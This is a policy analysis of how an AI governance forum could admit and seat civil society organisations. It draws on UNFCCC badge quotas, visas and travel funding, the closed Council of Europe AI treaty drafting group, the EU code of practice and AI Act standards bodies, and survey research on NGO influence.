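The UN's nine major groups are an easy starting point because governments already accept them. They would give unions, women, youth, indigenous peoples and researchers their own constituencies and keep business separate. But digital rights groups and AI safety groups would share the general NGO constituency, and no constituency would specifically represent disabled people, consumers or people whose benefits an algorithm can stop. Farmers would have one, although AI probably affects them less than it affects translators or call-centre workers.

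The voting method matters as much as the list. In a hypothetical example, 100 civil society organisations choose four speakers, and organisations of each kind vote together.

| Kind of organisation | Number | One pool, four votes each | One pool, ranked and proportional | One reserved place each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital rights | 55 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| AI safety | 25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade unions | 10 | 0 | 1 between them | 1 |
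| Disabled people's organisations | 10 | 0 | | 1 |

Under the first method, which is ICANN's without the weighting, the largest group wins every place. Under the proportional method, 21 votes guarantee a place. Digital rights groups fill two places and have 13 votes left over, and safety groups fill one and have four left over. The unions and disabled people's organisations can win the last place with their combined 20 votes only if they rank each other's candidates next. Reserved places protect both without a deal, but give a group of 55 organisations no more places than a group of ten.

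A mixture of reserved places and proportional voting seems best for AI. The forum could reserve some places for people who have a lot at stake but few organisations to represent them, such as workers whose jobs AI is changing, disabled people and people subject to automated decisions. Proportional voting could fill the rest, so that safety and digital rights groups wouldn't need each other's permission to be heard. Organisations could join more than one group, as ICANN's noncommercial members can, but should vote in only one. Otherwise, an NGO with enough staff to take part in many groups could help choose half the speakers.

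The forum would also need a way to add groups, because some of the people AI will affect most haven't organised yet. Existing constituencies have an interest in keeping newcomers out, and so does a secretariat short of meeting rooms. A published threshold, such as 15 organisations from three regions with a shared concern that no existing group covers, would give both less discretion. Unregistered associations should count toward the threshold, since only about a tenth of the disability caucus's members were admitted to the climate talks.

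## Sharing out scarce places

An organisation that has been admitted and has a constituency still needs badges for the people it wants to send. For the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, observers nominated 30,201 people for 10,270 places, according to the UNFCCC. By the Belém conference in 2025, the number of admitted NGOs had grown by a third, from 2,902 to 3,907 (the later figure is from Gilliver's *Who gets a seat at the table?*). The UNFCCC's *Quota allocation* (2025) reports over 39,000 nominees for 9,500 places at that conference, about one place for every four people.

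Places are even scarcer at the mid-year talks in Bonn, which prepare for the annual conference. For June 2026, more than 1,000 organisations nominated about 12,500 people for 2,000 places, according to the UNFCCC's *Quota allocation in the Online Registration System* (2026). Once 2,000 organisations apply, each will be able to send at most one person.

Nominations probably overstate demand, because organisations that expect their requests to be cut have a reason to ask for more places than they need. Many admitted organisations also rarely attend. The UNFCCC cites research that about 65 percent come to only one session. Still, a forum that admits nearly everyone who qualifies has to choose among them later, and the climate talks do much of this through a registration system.

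### How the secretariat sets badge quotas

For Belém, each organisation's contact person had to enter its nominees online by 17 August. The secretariat set the total number of places according to the venue's capacity, services and security, and the system gave each organisation a quota. Organisations could start confirming names on 15 September. They can usually ask for more places, but the secretariat has turned down some requests in recent years.

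When the secretariat announces the quotas, it gives the totals but no formula. According to its 2022 background note, the system works from a minimum allocation based on past no-show records. If those records cover individual organisations, a group whose delegates couldn't get visas one year may look unreliable the next.

Several people can share one place by using it on different days. This suits someone speaking at a single event, but it's less useful for following a two-week negotiation.

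The exhibition uses up places from the same quotas. The UNFCCC's *Options for increasing the participation of observer organizations from developing countries* (2024) reports that organisations rich enough to run a pavilion often request hundreds of places to be sure of having speakers. It suggests letting organisations hand back places they don't need, and treating an international federation and its national branches as one organisation. Sharman's *Towards a More Representative and Equitable COP?* (2024) mentions proposals for separate badges for the negotiations and the pavilions. An AI forum with an exhibition could issue separate badges from the start, so that a company's stand staff wouldn't take places from people who came to speak.

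### The 2024 reallocation as a test

The UN's Western European and Others group consists mainly of Western Europe, the United States, Canada and Australia. Its nationals made up 73 percent of observer participants at the Glasgow climate conference by the UNFCCC's 2022 count, or 68 percent by its 2024 count. Climate Home News' *Bigger share of COP29 badges for Global South NGOs upsets rich-country groups* (2024) points out that they made up half at the Dubai conference in 2023, although these countries have 12 percent of the world's population. In June 2024 governments asked the secretariat to encourage "a more diverse representation". The secretariat changed its algorithm for sharing out badges, and in August the Western group got 40 percent of the first allocation for that year's conference in Baku.

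Some organisations in rich countries lost most of their badges. Citizens' Climate International, a US group that usually got about 12 for itself and its partners, received two. A coordinator of the research constituency wrote to the UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, that the "drastic reduction" undermined the diversity it was meant to achieve. The coordinator argued that many northern organisations use their badges to bring young people and colleagues from developing countries, and warned that NGOs without badges would turn to governments for them, which would let governments control NGO access.

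Groups in developing countries were pleased. The Caribbean Climate-Smart Accelerator got six badges instead of its usual three. Climate Observatory, a Brazilian think tank, asked for eight and got seven. In earlier years it had received one or two, no matter how many it requested. Mohamed Adow, who directs the Nairobi think tank Power Shift Africa, called the new distribution fairer because people in the most vulnerable countries should be able to attend.

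Northern groups probably lost more places to the smaller venue than to the new algorithm. Observer numbers fell from 17,863 in Dubai to 10,951 in Baku. With half the places at both meetings, the Western group would have dropped from about 8,900 to 5,500. The cut to 40 percent would have removed another 1,100. Everyone else would have gone from about 8,900 to 6,600. These figures are rough, because the 40 percent applied to the first allocation and organisations could then ask for more. But they suggest that southern groups as a whole got a larger share of a much smaller total.

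The table combines the UNFCCC's attendance figures with its counts of participants by region. The last column gives the number of overflow badges that governments hand out.

| Conference | Observers registered | Western group's share of observer organisations, by headquarters | Western group's share of observer participants | Party overflow badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow 2021 | 11,000 | 71% | 68% or 73% | 6,225 |
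| Dubai 2023 | 17,863 | 66% | 50% | 23,774 |
| Baku 2024 | 10,951 | 63% | No figure | 12,784 |
| Belém 2025 | 11,072 | 61% | 37% | 8,979 |

Part of the drop to 37 percent in Belém comes from the location, because a region's share usually rises when one of its countries hosts. Latin America and the Caribbean supplied 43 percent of the observers there. The fairest comparison is with the 2014 conference in Lima, also in Latin America, where the Western group had 48 percent and Latin America and the Caribbean had 25. The Western share was 11 points lower in Belém than in Lima, which suggests that the secretariat's changes had some effect.

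Africans made up 7 percent of observers in Belém, compared with 9 percent in Lima and 17 percent in Dubai. The Asia-Pacific share was 12 percent, compared with 17 percent in Lima and 24 percent in Dubai. The secretariat had given priority to applications from the host's region, Latin America and the Caribbean, including all 140 that arrived in time. An AI forum should be careful about copying this. The Global Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, so giving priority to the host's region would favour Western organisations every year.

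Only provisional figures were available for Antalya when the conference opened in November 2026. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026) counts 92,934 people registered to attend in person, while TerraDaily reports about 44,000 accredited for Belém. The final Antalya figure will be lower if some registrants never collected a badge. These totals don't show the regional balance among NGOs, which may have shifted back towards the Western group, whose turn it was to provide the host.

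The UNFCCC's 2024 paper asked governments to define regional balance before choosing any of its options. Without a target, nobody can say whether 37 percent is too high or too low. In June 2024, the Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice told negotiators that they couldn't separate regional balance from the question of whose interests observers represent. An oil association based in a developing country improves the regional figures as much as a fishing cooperative does.

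A similar dispute arose over press conferences in Bonn in June 2026. Climate Action Network, which has more than 2,500 member organisations, initially got five slots for the whole session. Adow, who had welcomed the new badge quotas, called this a "deliberate narrowing of civic space", and the UN added two more. A UN spokesperson told Gilliver that the adjustments gave smaller organisations a fair chance, particularly those from the Global South. Both arguments have merit, because a slot can go to one small organisation or to a network that speaks for hundreds.

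### Ways around a quota

Badge quotas don't apply to people whom governments invite. Transparency International complains in *Lack of transparency over lobbying at UN climate talks undermines public trust* that some countries issue unlimited overflow badges, often at the expense of accredited observers. It names Azerbaijan, Russia and Brazil among the heaviest users in Baku. In Antalya, Nigeria registered 573 people on its official delegation and another 933 on overflow badges, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Ranks Third Among Countries With Highest Registered Participants* (2026). Türkiye registered more than 14,000 "host country guests", a category that had only about 1,000 people in Belém.

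Some of these badges go to NGOs, and Brazil also includes some NGOs in its official delegation. This can help a group that has no quota of its own, but the group then depends on a government's goodwill.

The research constituency had feared that northern NGOs would move to government badges in large numbers after 2024. The badge totals don't show who the guests worked for, so they can't settle whether this happened. The number of overflow badges per 100 observers fell from 133 in Dubai to 117 in Baku and 81 in Belém, but in Antalya the provisional total of overflow badges rose to 16,726. The UNFCCC's June 2026 draft conclusions recall an earlier invitation to governments to consider how their overflow badges affect hotel prices and observer participation, but they set no limit.

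Some people try to borrow a place, and the secretariat knows that people with no connection to an admitted organisation ask for its spare badges. Lending can help the groups that quotas serve badly, such as the Caribbean accelerator, which relied on other organisations' generosity before 2024. But it also creates a market for places. The UNFCCC's *Observer organizations at COP 30* warns that some admitted organisations sell commercial packages that promise places from their quotas, which it prohibits.

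Northern organisations can also nominate staff or partners from developing countries. This did not correct the imbalance in Glasgow, where Western organisations were 71 percent of the observer organisations and Western nationals were 73 percent of the participants. In Belém, Western organisations were 61 percent and Western nationals 37 percent. Northern organisations may have nominated many more southerners, or southern organisations may have brought larger delegations. A Kenyan who works for a London charity probably knows things that the head office doesn't, but the head office may still decide what the charity asks for. A forum should therefore publish both organisations' headquarters and participants' nationalities.

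### Travel money

Accreditation is of little use to someone who can't afford a place to stay. Before the Glasgow conference, a hotel room that normally cost £42 a night was on offer for £1,400, according to BBC reporting cited in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Marginalization of the marginalized* (2024). The foundation notes that young people on low pay and small southern organisations have to find extra funding or use their savings.

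Governments decided against a trust fund for observers and invited willing states to pay instead. The host in Dubai funded two representatives from each of the nine constituencies and 100 young delegates. If nobody belonged to both groups, that was 118 people, or less than 1 percent of the observers.

The UNFCCC's 2024 paper raised the idea of a trust fund again and suggested that organisations from rich countries could pay into it through revenue-based fees. This would make travel less dependent on what individual donors care about. But the paper also lists as an advantage that applicants would align their goals with the convention's to qualify. In an AI forum, such a condition could deny travel money to the people who disagree most with the organisers.

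A lack of money can still exclude observers after they arrive. *After Antalya* (Rekers and Rekers, 2026) describes financial, linguistic and institutional barriers for South American organisations. The Antalya conference closed on 22 November, almost two days late, without agreement on its main political text. Observers who couldn't afford another hotel night or a new flight would have missed the end of the talks.

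### Visas

The host government decides who gets a visa, so a delegate with a badge from the secretariat can still be refused one. Gilliver reports that 223 delegates from Africa and Asia had visa problems before the Bonn talks in 2025. Officials left 167 applications unprocessed, refused 25 and delayed 37. These add up to 229, so some people may be counted twice. Burundi, Cameroon, Egypt, Morocco and Rwanda had no representative. Reported cases then rose to 298, according to the German Institute of Development and Sustainability.

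These figures don't give a refusal rate because they leave out the number of applicants. Better reporting may also explain some of the increase. The individual cases are easier to interpret. Randa Khaled of the Egyptian group Greenish had accreditation, paid €150 for the application and submitted it on time, but still had no decision when the June 2026 session was under way. German officials had also rejected a Power Shift Africa employee who lives in Ghana.

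Environmental groups in Bonn asked for a digital visa system with decisions within a week, according to the Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice's *SB64 Intervention* (2026). Governments agreed to urge the authorities to simplify the process. Hosts can do more by taking visa applications online, as Dubai and Brazil did. Observers told the secretariat that Dubai's electronic visas had reduced some of their difficulties.

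Participants in the Global Dialogue asked for help with visas too. An AI forum could make a visa deadline part of its agreement with the host, and let an organisation replace a delegate whose visa is late. It could also publish the number of refusals and late decisions for each nationality, so that people don't mistake a delegation's absence for a lack of interest.

### Language and remote access

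The UN interprets the climate talks' plenary meetings into its six official languages. Side-event rooms have booths for interpreters, but the organisers have to find their own. A Brazilian farmers' group would have to work in a foreign language even in plenary, because Portuguese isn't one of the six. The secretariat now publishes its handbook for observers in all six, which helps people prepare but not follow a fast discussion in English. Its 2024 paper suggests that hosts offer interpretation at affordable rates.

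Remote attendees don't have to pay a fare or get a visa, and remote access can work quite well for listening. Online side events at the Glasgow conference drew an average of 240 people each. The secretariat offered every observer organisation ten virtual badges for the Baku conference.

Demand for virtual places has been weaker than this might suggest. About 6,000 people had virtual accreditation for Belém. Only 3,335 had registered for virtual access to Antalya when it opened, although in-person registration had doubled. The UNFCCC also reports limited online uptake at its 2024 and 2025 dialogues on climate education and public participation, even though it had trained facilitators for online groups. Time zones and poor connections probably put some people off. Much of the value of a climate conference also lies in informal conversations, which the secretariat calls critical to many participants'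 experience.

Remote access would suit a two-day AI meeting with a list of speakers better than a two-week negotiation. But a forum shouldn't use remote places to make its regional balance look better, because if most Africans attend by video while most Europeans attend in person, the Europeans have far better access to ministers.

### Dividing 1,000 places

This table uses invented inputs for an AI forum that has 1,000 places and has admitted 500 organisations. In the last column, a person whom AI affects strongly, for instance by ending their income, counts five times as much as someone it affects moderately.

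| Region | Organisations | People strongly affected (millions) | People moderately affected (millions) | Places by number of organisations | Places with equal regional shares | Places by affectedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North America | 300 | 30 | 170 | 600 | 250 | 291 |
| Asia-Pacific | 100 | 60 | 120 | 200 | 250 | 382 |
| Africa | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 | 250 | 200 |
| Latin America | 40 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 250 | 127 |

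Organisations in Europe and North America get the most places when each region's share is proportional to its number of organisations. They lose more than half of those places if regions get equal shares or if places are allocated by how much people are affected. Latin America gains most from equal regional shares, which give each of its organisations about six places. A group with two employees couldn't use that many, so larger organisations would probably take them. Asia does best when places are allocated by how much people are affected, because it has the most people with a lot to lose.

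The last column depends heavily on the weights. If everyone affected counted the same, Europe and North America would get 400 places instead of 291, and Africa would get 120 instead of 200. None of the three methods determines who gets the places within a region, so equal regional shares would help a bank lobby in Lagos and hurt a group of welfare claimants in Rotterdam.

Visas and fares then change the result. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95 percent of delegates from Europe and North America reach the meeting, but only 60 percent of the others do. With equal regional shares, about 238 people would come from Europe and North America and 450 from everywhere else, leaving about 312 places empty. If organisers give those places to people who can come at short notice, and all of them are from Europe and North America, that region ends up with 55 percent of the places. This is close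 to the 60 percent it would have had if places had been allocated in proportion to the number of organisations in each region.

As a compromise, the forum could give every admitted organisation one place and divide the other 500 among the regions in proportion to their number of strongly affected people. The regions would then get 400, 300, 193 and 107 places, in the order of the table. The forum could reserve its travel money for delegates filling the other 500 places. It should also keep a separate waiting list for each region, so that a late visa refusal in Nairobi frees a place for another African delegate.

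## Granting rights to speak, read drafts and write text

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In January 2023 its committee on AI admitted four more organisations as observers, including the European consumer federation BEUC. At the same meeting, the committee confirmed that observers could not attend the sessions where governments would draft a treaty on AI, according to its *Meeting Report* (2023).

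Admission can give an organisation up to four rights: to attend, to speak, to read drafts and to propose wording. An organisation that attends learns who wants what, and one that speaks can argue its case. Reading drafts lets it argue about the actual words while they can still change. If it proposes wording, the people who decide have to accept, alter or reject it. A vote would be a fifth right, which outsiders have at ICANN but rarely elsewhere. Forums grant the rights to attend and speak fairly readily. But a delegate can applaud a speech about strong safeguards and then agree to a clause with "may" where the speaker wanted "shall", and the speaker can't object without seeing the draft.

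### How the Council of Europe closed its drafting room

Civil society groups previously had better access. From 2019 to 2021, an expert committee called CAHAI worked out what a treaty on AI could contain. Civil society observers took part in all of its meetings, according to a 2023 article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence then took over to write the treaty. According to the official account, the new committee decided in September 2022 to set up a drafting group of "potential Parties", meaning those that could sign. This excluded NGOs and companies but included the United States and Canada, which aren't members of the Council of Europe.

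The United States proposed the closed group, and Canada and Britain supported it, according to *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report for businesses by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). The ICC says the committee never formally approved the proposal in September, although it was recorded as approved in the minutes. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, quotes the news outlet Euractiv as reporting that Washington made the proposal because it did not want countries' positions to become public. Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that the United States had put pressure on the secretariat, which wanted an American signature on the treaty. The US delegation had also opposed publishing the first draft, according to *The CoE Convention on AI* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, one of the excluded observers. That fits the reported motive, though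 no public American statement confirms it.

In January the committee openly discussed whether to let observers into the drafting group. Six observers, including the Center, AlgorithmWatch and the Istanbul Bar Association, asked to join the group or at least to watch it in silence. Four member states supported closer observation. The chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, replied that involving outsiders did not mean opening every discussion to everyone. Britain and the EU then suggested keeping the group closed, and according to the ICC, all the other countries agreed. The United States may have prompted the exclusion, but European governments had a chance to reverse it and didn't.

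As a substitute, the committee offered to hold a plenary meeting open to observers before and after each drafting session. Within a few days of each session, everyone in the plenary would receive the new draft with reasons for the changes, and could comment and propose wording until the next plenary.

This formally left observers with all four rights in some form. They mainly lost the chance to intervene while governments were still looking for a compromise. An NGO lawyer in the room could point out that a proposed phrase creates a loophole before any government has committed to it. Once dozens of governments have accepted the phrase, objecting means asking them to reopen a deal.

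### What the observers wanted and what the treaty says

AlgorithmWatch and six other groups wrote to the committee later that January. Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) asks the committee to treat CAHAI's final report as the baseline for protecting human rights. In another statement, observers objected to an EU proposal to begin with less important provisions such as the preamble, because CAHAI had already dealt with many of the hard questions (AlgorithmWatch). The drafting group's February session was to begin with the preamble and one late chapter. *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), reports that the observers wrote again in July to say they "deeply regret" their exclusion.

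By then the treaty's scope was in dispute. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) describes an American-led push to exclude private companies. Civil society groups campaigned for the treaty to cover companies and public bodies equally, and against a blanket exemption for national security.

Negotiators finished in March 2024, and the treaty opened for signature that September. Under Article 3, its obligations apply to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Each state must also address the risks from other private activity, either by applying the treaty's obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". A firm that sells hiring software to other firms could therefore face the treaty's obligations in one country and looser requirements in another. States don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests,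 although those activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. The treaty doesn't cover national defence.

The United States asked to keep observers out of the drafting group and argued against covering companies, and the finished treaty lets each state decide how far to cover them. This sequence looks bad, but it doesn't prove that the observers' presence would have changed these clauses. Governments already knew what the observers wanted. The United States could also have refused to sign a stricter treaty even with observers present, and several European governments had their own reasons to protect security agencies.

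The treaty also goes further than leaving companies out of its scope. Pressure from the observers may be part of the reason, or the pressure may have come from the EU alone. The rule that closed the drafting group to observers also kept out companies, including Meta and Microsoft, which attended the January plenary. They could still lobby governments at home, which is easier for a company with offices in many capitals than for a small NGO.

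### The EU's code of practice and the separate workshops

The EU let far more people comment on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps the companies behind models such as ChatGPT comply with the EU's 2024 AI Act. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary online on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Participants could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks. The Commission reports that the first draft drew 354 written submissions and that the chairs also took questions and ran polls in the working groups.

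Participants could read and criticise every draft, but they did not have equal access to the people writing it. The Commission invited model providers, as the code's "main addressees", to separate workshops with the chairs. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not to say who said it. Everyone else received high-level minutes.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with LobbyControl, criticises this arrangement. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. Euronews (2025) reported that they drew on interviews and lobbying papers and found that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. Civil society could often respond only with emojis on an online platform, according to a summary in CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. This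 may fairly describe online meetings with hundreds of people, but it can't describe the whole process, given the 354 written submissions. As the code neared completion, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

The Commission had a reason to hear providers separately, since a company won't describe its security weaknesses to a thousand people. But the company's competitors were invited to the same workshops, and it won't reveal many secrets in front of them either. One-to-one meetings would have protected secrets better, and the workshops could then have admitted a few people from civil society under the same rule.

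It is harder to tell how much the extra access changed the code. Meta refused to sign the final version in July 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, so the process didn't give every company what it wanted. The companies may still have weakened the code during drafting.

### Who writes the AI Act's standards

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, but leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Two private organisations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. If the Commission approves a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The committee's experts therefore have a large say in how much checking for discrimination is enough.

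CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people, mostly by searching LinkedIn for mentions of the committee. The last row of the table covers those outside the report's four categories.

| Type of member | People identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
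| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission put the number of experts at more than 200 and acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority". But in February 2026 the Commission cited a questionnaire from the previous year in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half.

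The difference could come from a change in membership or from how people are classified. In the LinkedIn sample, civil society, academia and all the others make up 45 percent. If the consultants called themselves independent, the total would be 62 percent. The count therefore depends heavily on who pays the consultants, which they don't have to disclose.

Neither method is very reliable. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants have an obvious reason to advertise their membership. The group also couldn't confirm every claim of membership. The Commission didn't say how many experts answered the questionnaire, and the results are on a platform the public can't access.

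Votes are less evenly spread than seats. Only national delegations vote on draft standards. Four European organisations representing small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers receive EU money to take part but cannot vote. A large company can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for BEUC, described a milder case on the record, in which experts from one company defended each other's comments from different countries. Two of the 89 members of the British committee that feeds into JTC 21 came from civil society.

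Organisations without a vote can still help write the text. Small Business Standards, for example, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Consumer representatives sit in all the working groups. But few people have time to draft. An officer in one national committee estimated that about twenty people keep up with the work and at most five write. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) gets about €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, and AI is only part of that work. One expert from a nonprofit needed nine months to get access to the documents.

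The choice of starting text can matter as much as the number of people taking part. Some experts wanted to reuse ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard to which large technology companies had contributed. The Commission judged it unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management rules because it addresses risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission's power to reject the result protected the public interest in this case without requiring an NGO vote.

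### Transparency around the standards committee

Working documents stay within the committee, and its experts may not reveal who else takes part. The public can see and comment on a draft only at the "public enquiry" stage, when it is nearly finished. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country can then comment without joining the national standards body. But the committee has set strict time limits for dealing with comments, which leave little time to make major changes in response.

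In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the committee to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and consultants to name their clients. The Commission answered that its rules for official expert groups would not suit standards work. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a reasonable objection to banning conflicts of interest but not to disclosing them, since the committee could publish every expert's employer without removing anyone.

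The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), accepts that the Commission reviews the standards properly and is working to involve civil society, but encourages it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Academics in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* want the Commission to go further and write some specifications itself through an open public process. The Commission had said in February that it wasn't planning to, but might reconsider if the standards turned out to be inadequate.

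### The AI Act's advisory forum in 2026

The AI Act also created an advisory forum, which ECNL calls the only formal body under the Act with a mandated role for civil society. The Commission appointed the forum's 174 members on 1 June 2026 from more than 700 applicants, and the forum first met on 19 June. Besides these appointees, five EU agencies and standards organisations, including CEN and CENELEC, have permanent seats.

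The appointments came nine months after applications closed. In April, more than 35 civil society groups and researchers had complained about the delay in a letter that ECNL (2026) published. By June, the forum had missed the chance to advise on guidelines for high-risk AI and on a package of amendments to the Act. An organisation can lose influence simply because a secretariat is slow to convene the body it belongs to.

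The law requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from registered non-profits, or 21 percent, and concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups working for rights and the public interest. The true share may be lower if some of the 36 are trade associations. But universities also count as non-commercial, so the figure doesn't show whether the Commission broke the balance requirement. An even split would require 87 non-commercial members, and at least 51 of them would have to come from outside the registered non-profits.

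The forum has modest powers. Members can write opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or of the AI Board, where EU governments sit. The Commission must consult the forum before it asks for new standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). Consultation gives members some influence over what a standards committee has to do, but not over the text it writes. In July the forum still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure. Its members elect the chairs and adopt the rules, so they can decide, for example, whether to publish minority opinions.

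The table sets out the rights of civil society participants in these processes.

| Process | Be present | Speak | See drafts | Propose wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty, 2023 procedure | In plenaries, not in the drafting group | In plenaries | Within days of each drafting session | In writing or in plenary, for states to consider |
| Code of practice | In plenaries and working groups, not in providers' workshops | In working groups | Yes, each draft | In written comments to the chairs |
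| AI standards, organisations inside the committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the four EU-funded organisations can't vote |
| AI standards, everyone else | No | No | At the public enquiry | In comments at the public enquiry |
| Advisory forum | In plenaries and subgroups | Yes | When the Commission consults it | In opinions that the Commission or the AI Board requests |

### The case for closed rooms

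Governments have good reasons to negotiate in private. A delegate may want to test a concession without committing to it, which is hard if the press reports it the next morning. NGOs know this too, and don't usually invite governments to their own strategy meetings.

But silent observers could keep positions confidential under the Chatham House rule, as the companies in the code's workshops did. A government might still worry that it could never identify a leaker among dozens of observers. That risk has to be weighed against the leaks that happen without observers in the room, such as Statewatch's publication of the treaty's first draft and governments' comments on it. Leaks also favour organisations with good contacts, so secrecy can make access more unequal.

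Speed is another reason for closing sessions to observers, since 40 organisations speaking for three minutes each on one article would take two hours. But that is an argument for limiting speeches, and the observers in Strasbourg had offered to stay silent. Even with the sessions closed, officials finished the treaty in March 2024 rather than in autumn 2023 as planned, although open sessions might have taken longer still.

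The most persuasive argument for restricting these rights is that states have to ratify a treaty, change their laws and answer to their parliaments, while an NGO can demand a clause without having to carry it out. This justifies leaving the final decision to governments, but not hiding the drafts, since parliaments and courts will later need to know what the words mean and why negotiators chose them. The argument also doesn't apply to the code of practice or the standards committee, where private experts write the text and companies have access that others lack.

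CAHAI's open meetings are weaker evidence of openness than they may seem, because its members were preparing a study and a list of possible elements, neither of which would bind a state. Governments probably found it easier to speak freely in front of observers when less was at stake.

### Opening part of the process

The climate talks have tried several compromises. Since 1998, observers have been able to attend contact groups, which are open to all governments, unless a third of the states object. The chair can still close a group at any time. Much of the bargaining takes place in smaller "informal" meetings, and in 2011 governments recommended opening at least the first and last of these when an item has no contact group. This lets observers learn each side's opening position and the result, while governments bargain privately in between. But outsiders can't tell who removed a phrase,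 and the last meeting is usually too late to restore it.

Observers are sometimes kept out for practical reasons. The UNFCCC explains that climate conference badges show a participant's category, but not why they came. So when UN security restricts an area for a high-level event, staff can only exclude whole categories. An observer who has followed a negotiation for a week then has to stay outside along with visitors to the pavilions. Intergovernmental organisations are often let in with governments because there are few such organisations.

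The value of the right to speak depends heavily on timing. Constituencies normally address the climate plenaries after governments have finished. When a closing session runs over, they may speak late at night to a half-empty hall, or the chair may ask them to submit statements in writing. The secretariat's count of 58 speaking opportunities in Glasgow therefore doesn't show how many negotiators were listening, or whether the text was already settled. A forum could let observers speak before negotiators start on each part of the text, which would take no extra time.

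Publishing drafts helps most when the reasons for changes are published too, as promised under the Strasbourg procedure. Readers who compare two versions can see that a word has gone, but not whether a government opposed it or a lawyer thought it redundant. Readers also need time. The code's participants had two weeks to comment, which is manageable for a company with a legal department but tight for an NGO that has to consult members in several languages.

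A forum can also require its drafters to answer comments in writing. US federal agencies have to respond to significant comments on their draft rules, and courts can strike down a rule if they don't. Answering the 354 submissions on the code's first draft would have taken one person about nine weeks at an hour each, though grouping similar arguments would have reduced this a lot. An answer is useful if it identifies the wording that changed or gives a reason for keeping the text as it was, but drafters under pressure may just write that they have "taken note".

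At the UN biodiversity talks, observers can propose wording directly, and it enters the draft if at least one government supports it. This lets NGOs offer exact wording while states keep control of the text. The rule works less well for groups that no government wants to be seen supporting. For instance, an NGO might struggle to find a sponsor for a proposal to restrict police use of facial recognition if most of the governments in the room use the technology.

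## Checking whether admission changes decisions

A clause proposed by an observer can end up in the final text without the observer having influenced it, because a government may have wanted the same clause anyway. Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015), in *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, define influence as the extent to which somebody causes outcomes that would not have happened without them. Researchers can't run the same negotiation with and without an NGO in the room, so they have to find a close comparison.

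Attendance counts don't show whether admission changes decisions. An organisation that ministers already listen to has more reason to pay for the trip, so influence may lead to attendance instead of the other way round. Governments may also admit groups they agree with and then adopt what both already wanted, as may have happened with family planning in the 1960s. And a group can succeed by preventing a change, which wouldn't be visible in the agreed text.

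### A survey of 423 NGOs

Tallberg and colleagues randomly sampled 900 NGOs, including business associations and trade unions, that worked with the UN's central bodies, the UN Environment Programme, the African Union, the Council of Europe or the Organization of American States. Between December 2011 and July 2012, 423 of them completed a questionnaire. Each rated its own impact on policy from 1 to 10, and its opportunities for involvement on a four-step scale from none to many.

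At the UN, NGOs with many opportunities rated their influence about 1.6 points higher than NGOs with none, after allowing for staff numbers, alliances, campaigning and the information they supplied. The gap was 3.3 points at the Environment Programme and 3.6 in the three regional organisations. NGOs that very commonly supplied information to the UN rated their influence about 2.3 points higher than those that supplied none. Neither larger staffs nor campaigning brought a consistent advantage. The researchers explain this as an exchange in which officials need information and NGOs want access. Most of the diplomats and UN officials they interviewed described a similar exchange.

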